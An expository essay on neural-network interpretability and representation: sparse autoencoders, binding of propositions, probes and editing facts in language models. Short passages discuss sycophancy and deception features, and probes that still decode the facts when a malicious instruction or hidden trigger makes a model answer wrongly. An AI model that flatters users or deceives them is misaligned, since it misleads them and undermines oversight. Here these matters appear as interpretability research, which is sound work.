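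Steering experiments have also compared the sparse code with the original activations. One way to make a model answer in French is to average its activations on French text, subtract the average for other text and add the difference to its activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, on a benchmark measuring both the language and the relevance of the answers, this method scored 84.5 when applied to the activations directly and 42.3 when applied to the sparse code. The two versions used different layers, so part of the gap may not be due to the autoencoder.

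Some studies favour autoencoders. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss one in which classifiers based on the sparse code beat classifiers based on the activations at the last token of a text. A classifier that can use all the tokens is harder to beat, and adding one to the 2025 comparison reduced the autoencoders' apparent advantage. An autoencoder's success therefore depends a good deal on how strong a competing classifier the researchers choose.

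### Finding what nobody was looking for

Defenders of autoencoders, including Peng and colleagues in 2025, reply that detecting known properties is the wrong test. An autoencoder produces millions of candidate features, and some may be properties that nobody would have thought to label for a probe.

Some evidence supports this. Few people would have guessed that Claude 3 Sonnet has one feature for such different errors in code. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also cites a study in which an autoencoder revealed undesirable features in a model trained to predict people's preferences, and another in which features helped remove bias from a classifier. It describes these results as promising but notes that each study examined a single example, and that the studies varied in how rigorously they compared the method with simpler ones.

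*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also tested uses closer to discovery, where a researcher might not know what to look for. Autoencoders initially seemed good at revealing misleading correlations and poor-quality labels in a dataset, but simple methods achieved similar results. An advantage in discovery is plausible, and a few cases support it, but it hasn't held up well in comparisons with good alternatives.

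The reply also works only for discovery. A feature can be useful to a researcher even if another random seed would have missed it, because the researcher can confirm it afterwards with new examples, a probe and an intervention. But an auditor who wants to know that a model has no feature for deceiving its users needs a complete dictionary. The missing London boroughs and the absorbed S words show why the auditor can't rely on today's dictionaries for this.

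### Does a "sycophancy" feature represent sycophancy?

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the truth. Templeton and colleagues found several features related to it. Willison quotes their list, which includes an empathy feature ("yeah, me too") and features for sycophantic praise and sarcastic praise. A feature with such a label could play several different roles, so the label alone doesn't show that the model has a concept of sycophancy.

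A flattery feature might represent flattery as a subject. It would then be active when the model reads a scene in which a courtier flatters a king, just as the bridge feature is active on a description of the bridge. Or it might make the model's own answers more flattering without representing anything, in the way that a state of someone's brain can make him stammer without being a thought about stammering.

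Steering alone can't separate these possibilities. If amplifying a feature makes the model praise a bad poem, the feature may have activated the concept of praise, or it may simply have made warm adjectives more likely. Even a use-based theory of content requires behaviour *directed at* what the state represents, and flattery is usually directed at a person or a poem, not at flattery itself. Different kinds of text would give better evidence:

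| What the model is processing | A feature for the concept of flattery | A feature that drives flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral definition of flattery | Active | Probably inactive |
| A story in which one character flatters another | Active | Perhaps active, if the model has to continue the flattery |
| A user's bad poem, which the model is about to praise | Active only if the model classifies its praise as flattery | Active |

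In the narrower, philosophical sense of "representation", a feature that merely drives flattering answers doesn't represent sycophancy, though it may still be useful to an engineer who wants to reduce flattery. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that autoencoders find features for both concepts and functions. Some features are hard to describe as concepts, such as those in Claude 3 Sonnet that are active at a particular position in a list, whatever the list contains.

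The addition feature could belong to both kinds. It responds to the meaning of a function's code and also makes the model add. Amplifying it changed both the model's arithmetic and its description of the function.

Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of features for lying and deception. A model can represent the concept of lying, or be capable of lying, without actually lying. A deception feature that is active while the model summarizes a spy novel is probably working as it should.

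### Sparse autoencoders in late 2026

Sparse autoencoders have become a standard tool despite these results. Researchers have published dictionaries for open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and the Gemma 3 family, so anyone can search for a feature without training an autoencoder first. The original design, which penalizes feature strengths, now serves mainly as a baseline for newer ones. But researchers comparing designs have rarely checked whether the differences are larger than those between random seeds.

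In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues recommend treating extracted features as one valid approximation rather than as the network's true features, and reporting how many return when training starts from another seed. They consider probes and other supervised methods potentially more reliable when researchers have already chosen a concept to study. In another survey from that year, Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even if the explanation of how it works turns out to be wrong.

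Some researchers now change the language model to suit the autoencoder, by training it further while requiring its activations to be sparse sums of a fixed dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that the model largely keeps its performance. One version also keeps the dictionary's directions nearly at right angles to each other, so that each activation vector has only one sparse code. This removes much of the uncertainty about which features are present, but only in the altered model. Researchers who want to explain the original model still have to show that it works in the same way as the altered one.

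## How can a network represent a whole proposition?

If a network's features for *dog*, *bites* and *man* are all active, its input may have been "The dog bites the man" or "The man bites the dog". Adding a feature for *not* doesn't help much, because "The dog bites the man, but the man doesn't bite the dog" would activate the same four features as "The man bites the dog, but the dog doesn't bite the man". The network has to mark which of the things it represents belong together, and in which roles, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

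How a network can represent a proposition depends partly on what a proposition is. Chalmers describes one standard view, on which propositions are structures composed of concepts. To represent that the dog bites the man, a network then needs something for the dog, the biting and the man, and some arrangement of them. On another view, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A network then only needs states that separate the worlds where the dog bites the man from those where it doesn't.

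### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that connectionist networks can't represent propositions in the way that thinking requires. They compared networks with what they called classical models, in which thoughts are built like sentences. In these models, a complex symbol literally contains simpler symbols, as "John loves Mary" contains "Mary", and mental processes depend on this structure. For example, a classical machine can follow the rule of writing "P" whenever "P and Q" is on its tape, for any propositions P and Q, however complex.

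A network can infer "A" from "A and B" if it has a unit for "A and B" with a connection to a unit for "A". The label "A and B" contains an "A", but the unit itself has no part that stands for A, and the network needs another connection for every other inference of the same form. Spreading each representation over many units does not change this, because the parts of a pattern need not have contents of their own.

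Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known argument concerns systematicity: the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. We don't meet people who can understand "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". A classical model explains this easily, because both thoughts have the same parts and the same form. A network with a separate unit for each thought could have either one without the other.

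Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from productivity, the capacity to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland had denied that people have this capacity, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this difficulty to limited memory and pointed out that people easily follow other long, nested sentences. The argument from systematicity is harder to avoid because it doesn't assume that the capacity is unlimited.

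One repair is to combine concepts and roles in single features, such as *John as agent* (the one who acts) and *Mary as patient* (the one acted on). This works for one simple sentence but can fail when two are joined. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" both activate *John as agent*, *loves*, *Mary as patient*, *Bill as agent*, *hates* and *Sally as patient*. Narrower features, such as *agent of a loving of Mary*, would separate the two sentences, but a network would then need about as many features as there are sentences. Even those features couldn't separate "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

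Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that a network can implement a symbol system, but said that connectionism would then explain how the brain's hardware runs a classical mind, and would not rival the classical account of thinking. Smolensky tried to avoid this conclusion. He proposed a way for activation vectors to have constituents, and argued that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but in practice realize them only approximately. On his view, symbols explain much but not all of what a network does.

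### One unit for each proposition

The simplest solution is to give "the dog bites the man" one unit and "the man bites the dog" another. The network doesn't have to bind the dog and the man to their roles, and an observer can read each proposition from the activation of one unit.

Giving each proposition its own unit takes too many units. McCoy and colleagues used 80 nouns and 16 verbs in one set of test sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet". If any noun can be the subject or the object, these 96 words make 80 × 16 × 80 = 102,400 propositions. Joining any two of them with "and" makes about ten billion more. By contrast, having one unit for each word in each role takes only 80 + 16 + 80 = 176 units. Giving each proposition an overlapping direction instead of its own unit would take fewer units, but the network would still have to learn each proposition separately, and what it learned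 about one would not carry over to the others.

A network can still give each proposition its own direction when there are few enough propositions. Othello-GPT does this for propositions of the form "E6 is mine", of which there are only 192, because each of the 64 squares has three possible states. The resulting representation of the board is more like a map than a set of sentences. Chalmers counts map-like states among what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, because a map can be right or wrong about the world without being structured like a sentence.

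### A state as an assignment of truth values

A network doesn't need separate units for compound propositions if an observer reads its whole state at once. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) defines this kind of reading in general terms. The definition relies mainly on an encoding map, which links each state of the network to one or more interpretations. An interpretation assigns *true* or *false* to every atomic proposition, meaning every proposition that isn't built from others with words such as "and" or "not".

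In the simplest encoding map, each atomic proposition has its own unit, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Let unit A stand for "the dog bites the man" and unit B for "the man bites the dog":

| State (A, B) | A and not B | A or B | A if and only if B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | true | true | false |
| (0, 1) | false | true | false |
| (1, 1) | false | true | true |
| (0, 0) | false | false | true |

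The states of two units determine the truth of every sentence built from A and B, so negation needs no unit of its own. The state (1, 0) doesn't specify whether it is raining, so it corresponds to the set of all worlds, rainy or dry, in which the dog bites the man and the man doesn't bite the dog. This applies the possible-worlds view of propositions to a network.

D'Avila Garcez and Odense work out what a network represents overall by combining the interpretations of the states it settles into. One of their examples is a network with two units that always ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first state corresponds to the worlds in which A and B are both false, and the second to those in which both are true. Together, the two sets contain exactly the worlds in which "A if and only if B" is true. The network therefore encodes that sentence, although no unit stands for it and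 neither state alone expresses it. If the observer instead kept only the worlds that the two sets share, there would be none, and the network would encode a contradiction.

Using one unit per atomic proposition still requires too many units when the propositions concern many objects. Suppose a network has to judge whether the handwritten digit in one picture is smaller than the digit in another. A thousand pictures make a million ordered pairs, each with its own atomic proposition. d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe an alternative in which atomic propositions are distributed. The activation pattern over one group of input units represents the first picture, the pattern over another group represents the second, and a single output unit represents the truth value of "the first digit is smaller than the second". With pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, this takes 1,568 input units and one output unit,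 plus any hidden units in between.

A single state now expresses only one atomic proposition, so the observer has to combine the states from all possible inputs, this time by keeping only the worlds they share. Swapping the two pictures produces the converse proposition on the same units. The network solves the binding problem for this one relation by giving each place in the relation its own group of units.

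The weak point of this approach is the choice of encoding map. Suppose an output unit is on only when both of its input units are on. If "on" means true, the unit computes *and*. If "on" means false, its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes *or*. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point about brains, claiming that under a suitable mapping the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. d'Avila Garcez and Odense accept that with no restrictions on the map, any network encodes any set of sentences. They suggest requiring the map to fit the data the network learns from, but concede that nobody has stated general conditions for this. Interventions provide at least a partial check. If turning on the unit for "the dog bites the man" makes the network answer as though the dog had bitten him, the mapping describes something the network does.

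### Binding concepts to roles

Giving each proposition a unit or a truth value does not represent its internal structure. The units for "the dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" have nothing in common, which was the point of the systematicity objection. Smolensky's solution, the tensor product, builds both propositions from the same concepts in different roles.

Every concept and every role has a vector. Let *dog* be (1, 0), *man* (0, 1), *agent* (1, 0) and *patient* (0, 1). The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, is a table of every number in the first multiplied by every number in the second:

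$$\text{dog}\otimes\text{agent}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{man}\otimes\text{patient}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the products gives the representation of the whole proposition (the verb would have a role of its own, left out here to keep the tables small):

| Proposition | Sum of the concepts alone | Sum of the tensor products |
|---|---|---|
| The dog bites the man | (1, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
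| The man bites the dog | (1, 1) | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) |

Plain addition loses the difference between the propositions, and the tensor product keeps it. To find the agent, multiply the matrix by the agent vector:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\text{dog}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\text{man}$$

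This step, called unbinding, only involves weighted sums, so the next layer of a network can carry it out.

With these role vectors, the first column of the matrix is a slot for the agent and the second a slot for the patient, much like the separate groups of units for two pictures. The method also works when role vectors overlap. If *patient* is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the matrix for "the dog bites the man" has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the agent vector gives (1, 0.6), which is *dog* plus 0.6 times *man*. Multiplying it by (1, −0.75) gives exactly *dog*, (1, 0), because that vector has a dot product of 1 with *agent* and 0 with *patient*. Such a vector exists for every role if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

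The number of units is the length of a concept vector times the length of a role vector. With 100 numbers for each concept and ten for each role, 1,000 units can represent any concept in any of ten roles. A nested proposition needs more units. In "Sue thinks the dog bites the man", what Sue thinks is itself a matrix, so binding it to a role multiplies its size by ten again. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations (1991), one of several related schemes, keep the vector at a fixed length but add some noise.

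The roles *agent* and *patient* are still not enough when one clause is about John and Mary and another is about Bill and Sally. If the network adds up the bindings for both clauses, John and Bill are both agents, and the sum doesn't show which of them loves Mary. Each role has to specify its clause, as in *agent of the first clause*. A designer can build that role by binding *agent* to *first clause*, which keeps the number of basic vectors small. The same method can attach *not* to one clause without affecting the other.

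### Whether the constituents are really there

In their 1990 reply to Smolensky, Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a classical symbol's constituents are present whenever the symbol is. For example, anyone who writes "John loves Mary" has also written "Mary". A network that uses tensor products has only the final list of activations, and the separate products for John and Mary need never occur anywhere in the network. They concluded that these constituents can't cause anything, and therefore can't explain why thought is systematic.

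The small example supports their point. For two other vectors, $p=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $q=(-0.8,\,0.6)$, adding $p\otimes p$ and $q\otimes q$ also gives the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The numbers for "the dog bites the man" are therefore also the sum of different concepts in different roles, just as 7 is both 3 + 4 and 5 + 2. An observer who knows only the activations can't tell which sum is right.

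Smolensky accepted that the causal interactions are among individual activations, but maintained that the constituents explain what the network computes. A defender can add that the network also includes weights, and that if those of a later layer multiply the matrix by the agent vector and use the result, the network's behaviour depends on which concept fills the agent role. One can test this by subtracting *dog* ⊗ *agent*, adding *cat* ⊗ *agent* and checking whether the network now answers as if a cat had done the biting. Such a constituent isn't a separate piece of the vector, but the same is true of any feature that corresponds to a direction.

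Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that nothing forces a network to use tensor products, so a network could be unsystematic. They are right, and this makes systematicity something to look for in trained networks.

### World states in language models

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li and colleagues searched two older language models, BART and T5, for representations of propositions about changing situations. Some of the texts they gave the models list the contents of several beakers and then describe what someone does to them. Others come from a text adventure game.

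To test a proposition such as "the second beaker has 3 green", Li and her colleagues wrote it as a sentence and had the language model encode it. Their probe then compared this encoding with the model's activations for the text. For each beaker, it averaged the activations at only the eight tokens that gave the beaker's initial contents, then chose the most likely final state from all the possible ones. Those tokens describe the beaker before anything has happened to it, so if the probe finds the final state there, the model must have updated its activations for the beaker from the later text. Li and her colleagues reported that a linear probe could read the current state, and that editing the activations changed the models' output in predictable ways.

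Much of the binding here comes from position, because the second beaker's contents are represented at the tokens for that beaker. But a probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the state it decodes. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) judged models of this kind by their own predictions, got less favourable results, and concluded that the models either don't capture the state of the world or don't use it.

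A probe can also mistake a list of mentioned things for a set of true propositions. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) separates the two with texts about objects in seven boxes. In one example, the text mentions nine objects, but the jar is no longer in any box at the end. The paper trains probes for 100 possible objects on three different questions:

| What the probe has to predict for each object | Right answers in the example | Score for always answering "no" or "not present" |
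|---|---|---|
| Whether the text mentions it | 9 mentioned | 91% |
| Which box it is in at the end, if any | 8 in boxes | 92% |
| Whether it is in Box 1 at the end | 3 in Box 1 | 97% |

High accuracy means little when most propositions are false, as the last column shows. A probe that only detected which objects the text mentions would get 94% on the question about Box 1, even though it would wrongly include six objects, one of them the jar.

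### Names, jobs and binding IDs

Unlike the networks of the 1980s, a transformer has a separate activation vector for every token at each layer. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt argue that language models use these vectors to give things that belong together the same label, which they call a binding ID. In the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist," the vector at "Greg" encodes Greg and a binding ID, and the vector at "nurse" encodes the job and the same ID. The vectors at "Laura" and "physicist" share a different ID. To answer a question about Greg, the model retrieves the job with his ID.

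Addition is enough to link each person to a job as long as the tokens stay separate. If the model added all four vectors together, the total would contain both people, both jobs and two copies of each ID, and that total would be the same if Greg were the physicist.

Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea by moving activations. When they swapped the vectors for the two attributes, the model still matched each attribute with the right entity, so it wasn't relying on the attributes' positions in the text. They also tested the IDs more directly by changing them while leaving the attributes alone.

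*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined nine models on ten binding tasks and reports that a mechanism based on the order of the entities works well for those near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. There, the models also rely on a lexical mechanism, which finds an entity through what it is paired with, and a reflexive one, which points directly at the entity. An observer who knew only the order-based labels would therefore misread many pairs in a long list.

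Feng, Russell and Steinhardt used binding IDs to read whole propositions in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024). Ordinary probes first identify the names and jobs at each token. The researchers then compare the tokens within a binding subspace, a small set of directions along which things that belong together are similar. Suppose the positions in this subspace are (1, 0) for Greg, (0, 1) for Laura, (0.9, 0.2) for *nurse* and (0.1, 0.8) for *physicist*. The dot product is 0.9 for Greg and *nurse* but 0.1 for Greg and *physicist*, so the method outputs "Greg works as a nurse".

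They trained these propositional probes on simple template sentences, and the probes also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. In some tests, a malicious instruction, a hidden trigger or gender bias led the model to give a wrong answer, and the decoded propositions remained closer to the text than the answers did. The model had apparently represented the facts correctly and then failed to report them. (Whether it also believed them is another matter.)

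The method covers only a closed world, with a fixed list of names, properties and relations. It also builds propositions by pairing things that belong together, and "Greg isn't a nurse" pairs Greg with nursing as closely as "Greg is a nurse" does. Reading negation would require an addition, such as a probe for whether the pairing is asserted or denied.

### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

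In August 2026, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues reported a direct search for tensor products. They train a second model, which can produce only sums of tensor products passed through one linear transformation, to match the vectors of the network they are studying as closely as possible. They then replace the network's vectors with these approximations and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right output.

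They first applied this to small networks that reverse lists of letters, such as Q M Z. The method requires someone to choose the roles beforehand. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the imitations gave the right output at least 99.98% of the time for all ten copies of one network. When all letters had the same role, which amounts to plain addition, the imitations did badly. Plain addition worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task for which the original order is irrelevant. This is a useful control because it shows that the method finds structure where the task requires it and can do without it elsewhere.

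The main experiments used GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the variable parts of the input with imitations at every layer. When the imitations used roles suited to each task, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points. The imitations worked best when each token's vector included bindings for all the earlier tokens as well as its own.

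They then edited single bindings, as in the test with the dog and the cat. Starting from "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted *polite* as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as though it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits of this type succeeded 98% of the time for adjectives and 89% for prepositional phrases, and the average over 31 types of edit was 90%. Editing the vectors at a word was usually enough to replace it with another word. Changing a word's role required edits at other tokens too, so reading only the word's own token may miss part of the structure.

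A sceptic could still suspect that the network has one indivisible feature for each word in each role, like the *John as agent* features that Fodor and Pylyshyn dismissed. To check this, McCoy and colleagues left certain combinations out when training the imitations, such as C in third position, and tested whether the imitations could handle them anyway. If every combination had an unrelated vector, the best strategy for $n$ missing combinations would be to put the leftover items in the empty places at random, which succeeds with probability

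$$\frac{1}{n!}$$

or one time in six for three of them. In nearly every case the imitations did much better than this. (Arithmetic in GPT-OSS was one exception.) The networks must therefore combine words and roles in a regular way, which answers the charge that vectors can't have reusable constituents.

It answers the systematicity objection less completely. The network had already encountered the missing combinations, which were new only to the imitation. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that networks often do poorly on combinations that are new to them. In earlier work by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object, a difficulty that a person who has learned the word doesn't have. Training may produce regular representations only for the combinations it includes.

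McCoy and colleagues found some support for Smolensky's claim that networks are only approximately symbolic. They trained a decoder to reconstruct whole sentences from the vector at the final full stop, and compared its accuracy on the network's real vectors with its accuracy on imitations they built from each sentence's words and positions. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder got 71% of complex sentences exactly right from the real vectors and 96% from the imitations. They infer that the real vectors contain a noisy version of a structure that the imitations reproduce cleanly. But because they built each imitation from the actual sentence, it may also restore information that the real vector has lost.

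The full-stop vectors also raise doubt about whether these structures are propositions. For complex sentences, roles based on word order fitted the vectors much better than roles based on grammar. But "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" express the same proposition with different word orders and different grammatical subjects. In the GPT-OSS tasks, task-specific roles, including grammatical ones, did better than roles based on word order. Those roles are closer to who did what to whom, but a stricter test would check whether the model binds the dog to the same role in the active and passive sentences.

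## Does any part of a network hold one particular belief?

When McCoy and colleagues moved *polite* from the tourists to the economists, they changed what GPT-OSS represented about a sentence it was processing. A belief lasts beyond the processing of one sentence, so a network would presumably have to store it in its weights. Ramsey and colleagues built their small animal network to argue that, in some networks, no part of the weights is the belief that dogs have fur.

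### What common sense expects of a belief

The argument starts from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires. Ramsey and colleagues claim that folk psychology treats beliefs as separate states that have meaning and that cause other beliefs and behaviour. They call this view propositional modularity.

Everyday judgments seem to support the idea that beliefs are separate states. We can make sense of Henry waking from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. We also think that a belief can be active on one occasion and idle on another. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and either belief is enough to conclude that the butler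 is lying. We assume there is a fact about which one he used. He may have reasoned only from his belief about the train, without using his belief about the hotel.

Older computer models of memory store each belief separately. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. Deleting that node removes one belief, and a search through the network either reaches the node or doesn't.

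### Seventeen sentences about animals

Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, it has 68 weights and five biases. Ramsey and colleagues trained it on ten true sentences and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It then correctly classified two new sentences, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. The only true training sentence about legs was about dogs.

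The network stores the information that dogs have fur in the sense that it correctly judges the sentence "Dogs have fur." But each judgment depends on many weights and hidden units, and each weight contributes to the network's answers for many sentences. Ramsey and his co-authors conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about dogs and fur played a role when the network judged some other sentence.

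Network B was trained on the same sentences as Network A, plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra sentence would add a node. The differences between Networks A and B are spread widely over the weights, and no group of them is recognizable as the added belief. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two copies of Network A trained from different random weights would probably also differ throughout their weights.

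One could train any number of such networks on slightly different lists that all include "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues also argue that these networks would share no feature that a theory of units and weights could describe. Common sense treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a psychological kind, about which one can make general predictions, but in connectionist terms they would not form a kind.

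Ramsey and his co-authors argue that if networks like these turn out to be the best account of human memory, then beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, doesn't exist. The claim covers only networks whose storage is widely distributed and whose hidden units have no readable meaning, and only if researchers offer them as models of thinking itself, not of the underlying hardware. Ramsey and his co-authors take no position on whether human memory works this way. They point out that someone who finds it absurd to deny beliefs can instead conclude that human memory doesn't work this way. So critics don't refute the conditional claim by saying that these networks can't scale up, or can't learn a single fact without massive retraining.

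### Adding a belief by hand

"Fish have eggs" is an awkward example for the argument because it is the only sentence that activates the first two predicate units, so the weights leading out of those units have no effect when the network processes the other sixteen sentences.

An engineer could therefore add the sentence to Network A without retraining. For each hidden unit, they would copy the sixth predicate unit's weight to the first predicate unit, and set the second's weight to zero. "Fish have eggs" would then produce exactly the same hidden activations as "Fish have fins", so the network would accept it. None of the other sixteen answers would change. The network would also reject "Dogs have eggs", because it rejects "Dogs have fins".

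Only eight weights are involved, and they have no effect unless the sentence is about eggs. But they only make the network treat eggs like fins, and the shared weights do the rest of the computation. This method also wouldn't work for "Dogs have fur", because every input unit that this sentence turns on is also used for other sentences. Whether a network can gain one belief in isolation therefore depends on exactly how it encodes sentences, and knowing that the encoding is "distributed" isn't enough to tell.

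### Where the belief might be

Ramsey and colleagues consider the objection that a separate code for each belief may exist but be hard to see. A word processor can scatter parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, where it would be hard to find. But someone who knew the system well could erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they can't rule out something similar in a trained network, and that finding it would seriously undermine their argument. They argue that critics must show that such a code is likely, not just possible.

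Other critics identify the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of hidden-unit activity that the sentence "Dogs have fur" produces, but such a pattern is too short-lived to be a lasting belief. A better candidate is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and his co-authors object that this disposition can't be separated from the network's other dispositions, because the same weights produce them all. Unlike Clouseau's beliefs, one of these dispositions can't be active while another is idle.

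Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replies that lasting (dispositional) beliefs and active (occurrent) ones need not have the same explanation. She adds that symbolic models have a similar problem, because they store too few symbols to cover everything a person believes and so must also treat many beliefs as dispositions.

Her suggestion works well for a network that reasons in steps. If the network produces a pattern for "the train doesn't run" while reasoning to "the butler is lying", but not one for "the hotel is closed", the first belief was active and the second was idle. Network A can't reason in steps because it judges each sentence in a single pass and never infers one from another. The reply about dispositions is therefore much stronger against Network A than against networks in general.

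### Shared weights with separate effects

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, argue against the assumption that when the units and connections behind one representation are active, everything else stored in them is active too. They offer a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

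A made-up network with two weights shows how this is possible. It has two input units connected to one output unit, and it must output 3 for the cue (1, 1) and 1 for the cue (1, −1).

| What the network stores | First weight | Second weight | Answer to (1, 1) | Answer to (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first fact | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Only the second fact | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both facts | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

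Both weights store both facts, and both carry a signal for either cue. But when the cue is (1, 1), the second fact contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so deleting it changes both weights without changing the answer to that cue. A fact can therefore have no effect on an answer even when the weights that store it are carrying a signal.

This works perfectly only because the two cues are at right angles. The sentences in Network A overlap, so one sentence's contributions wouldn't cancel when the input is another sentence. An observer also needs to know the cues, because the values 2 and 1 alone don't show how to divide the weights.

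The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test for whether a belief caused an action that doesn't require separate parts. As Stich describes it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 wouldn't have called if they hadn't believed there had been a crash, but would still have called if they hadn't believed that cats have fur.

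Stich objects that the test fails for Clouseau. Clouseau may reason from his belief about the train even if, without it, he would have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. The test then wrongly implies that his belief about the train did not cause the conclusion. Ablation has the same weakness when either of two cat units is enough on its own for a task. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by recording which patterns occurred on the occasion in question, instead of asking what the network would have done without one of them.

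### Does common sense say how beliefs are stored?

Egan accepts that distributed networks have no separate part for each proposition. She argues that the representation of a proposition can still have a causal role, because a state that extends over a whole network can have effects. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which causes the condition even though the complex of molecules that makes it up may have no special significance in biochemistry.

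On her minimalist view, beliefs in folk psychology are internal states that have content and cause behaviour, however they are built. By about the age of six or seven, children can explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires without any theory of mental architecture. Few discoveries could refute folk psychology on this view. One would be that Martians remotely control most people's movements, because those people's behaviour would then not come from their own beliefs.

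In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark thinks that saying what someone believes describes the skills of a whole organism, not the state of some subsystem. If an elaborate artificial system knows that a sonar signal comes from a mine, this knowledge appears in a wide range of responses. Many specialized networks may contribute to those responses, so we shouldn't expect to find the knowledge in any one of them.

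Both replies defend beliefs by loosening the requirements for something to count as one. Egan's is convincing on whether a distributed belief can have effects. The Clouseau case remains harder, because common sense also distinguishes between two beliefs that would have had the same effect, and an observer needs some internal difference to tell which one produced it.

Stich came to doubt the last step of the 1990 argument. Beliefs could exist even if folk psychology is wrong about them, just as the planets exist even though Ptolemy was badly wrong about them. The 1990 paper treated the question of whether beliefs exist as a judgment about how much the new theory's entities differ from the old theory's. Stich later argued that no correct theory of reference settles such cases, and that the claim that beliefs don't exist is probably neither true nor false.

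### Editing one fact in a language model

The 1990 concession about a hidden code suggests an experiment. If a trained network has such a code, researchers should be able to find and change one fact without disturbing the others. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

Their method for finding a fact, causal tracing, compares three runs of the model. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation vector from the first run. The effect of that vector is

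$$P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Restoring vectors near the end of the network at the last word helped, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. Restoring vectors in the middle layers at the subject's last token also had a large effect. Further tests pointed to the feed-forward part of these layers, which processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues proposed that this part retrieves facts about the subject.

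To edit a fact, they treated a weight matrix $W$ in one of these layers as a memory. The pattern of hidden units for the subject acts as a key $k$, and the output $Wk$ is the stored value. To replace the value for one key $k_*$ with a new value $v_*$, they change the matrix to

$$W'=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}$$

Here $C$ records how strongly the units are active, alone and together, on ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Multiplying it by any other key $k$ gives the old value plus a fraction of the change:

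$$\frac{k_*^TC^{-1}k}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}$$

If the keys have length 1 and $C$ makes no difference, this fraction is their dot product. A key whose dot product with the Eiffel Tower's key is 0.3 therefore receives 30% of any change to its location. The method chooses the edit that disturbs ordinary keys least, but can't avoid disturbing keys that overlap with the edited one.

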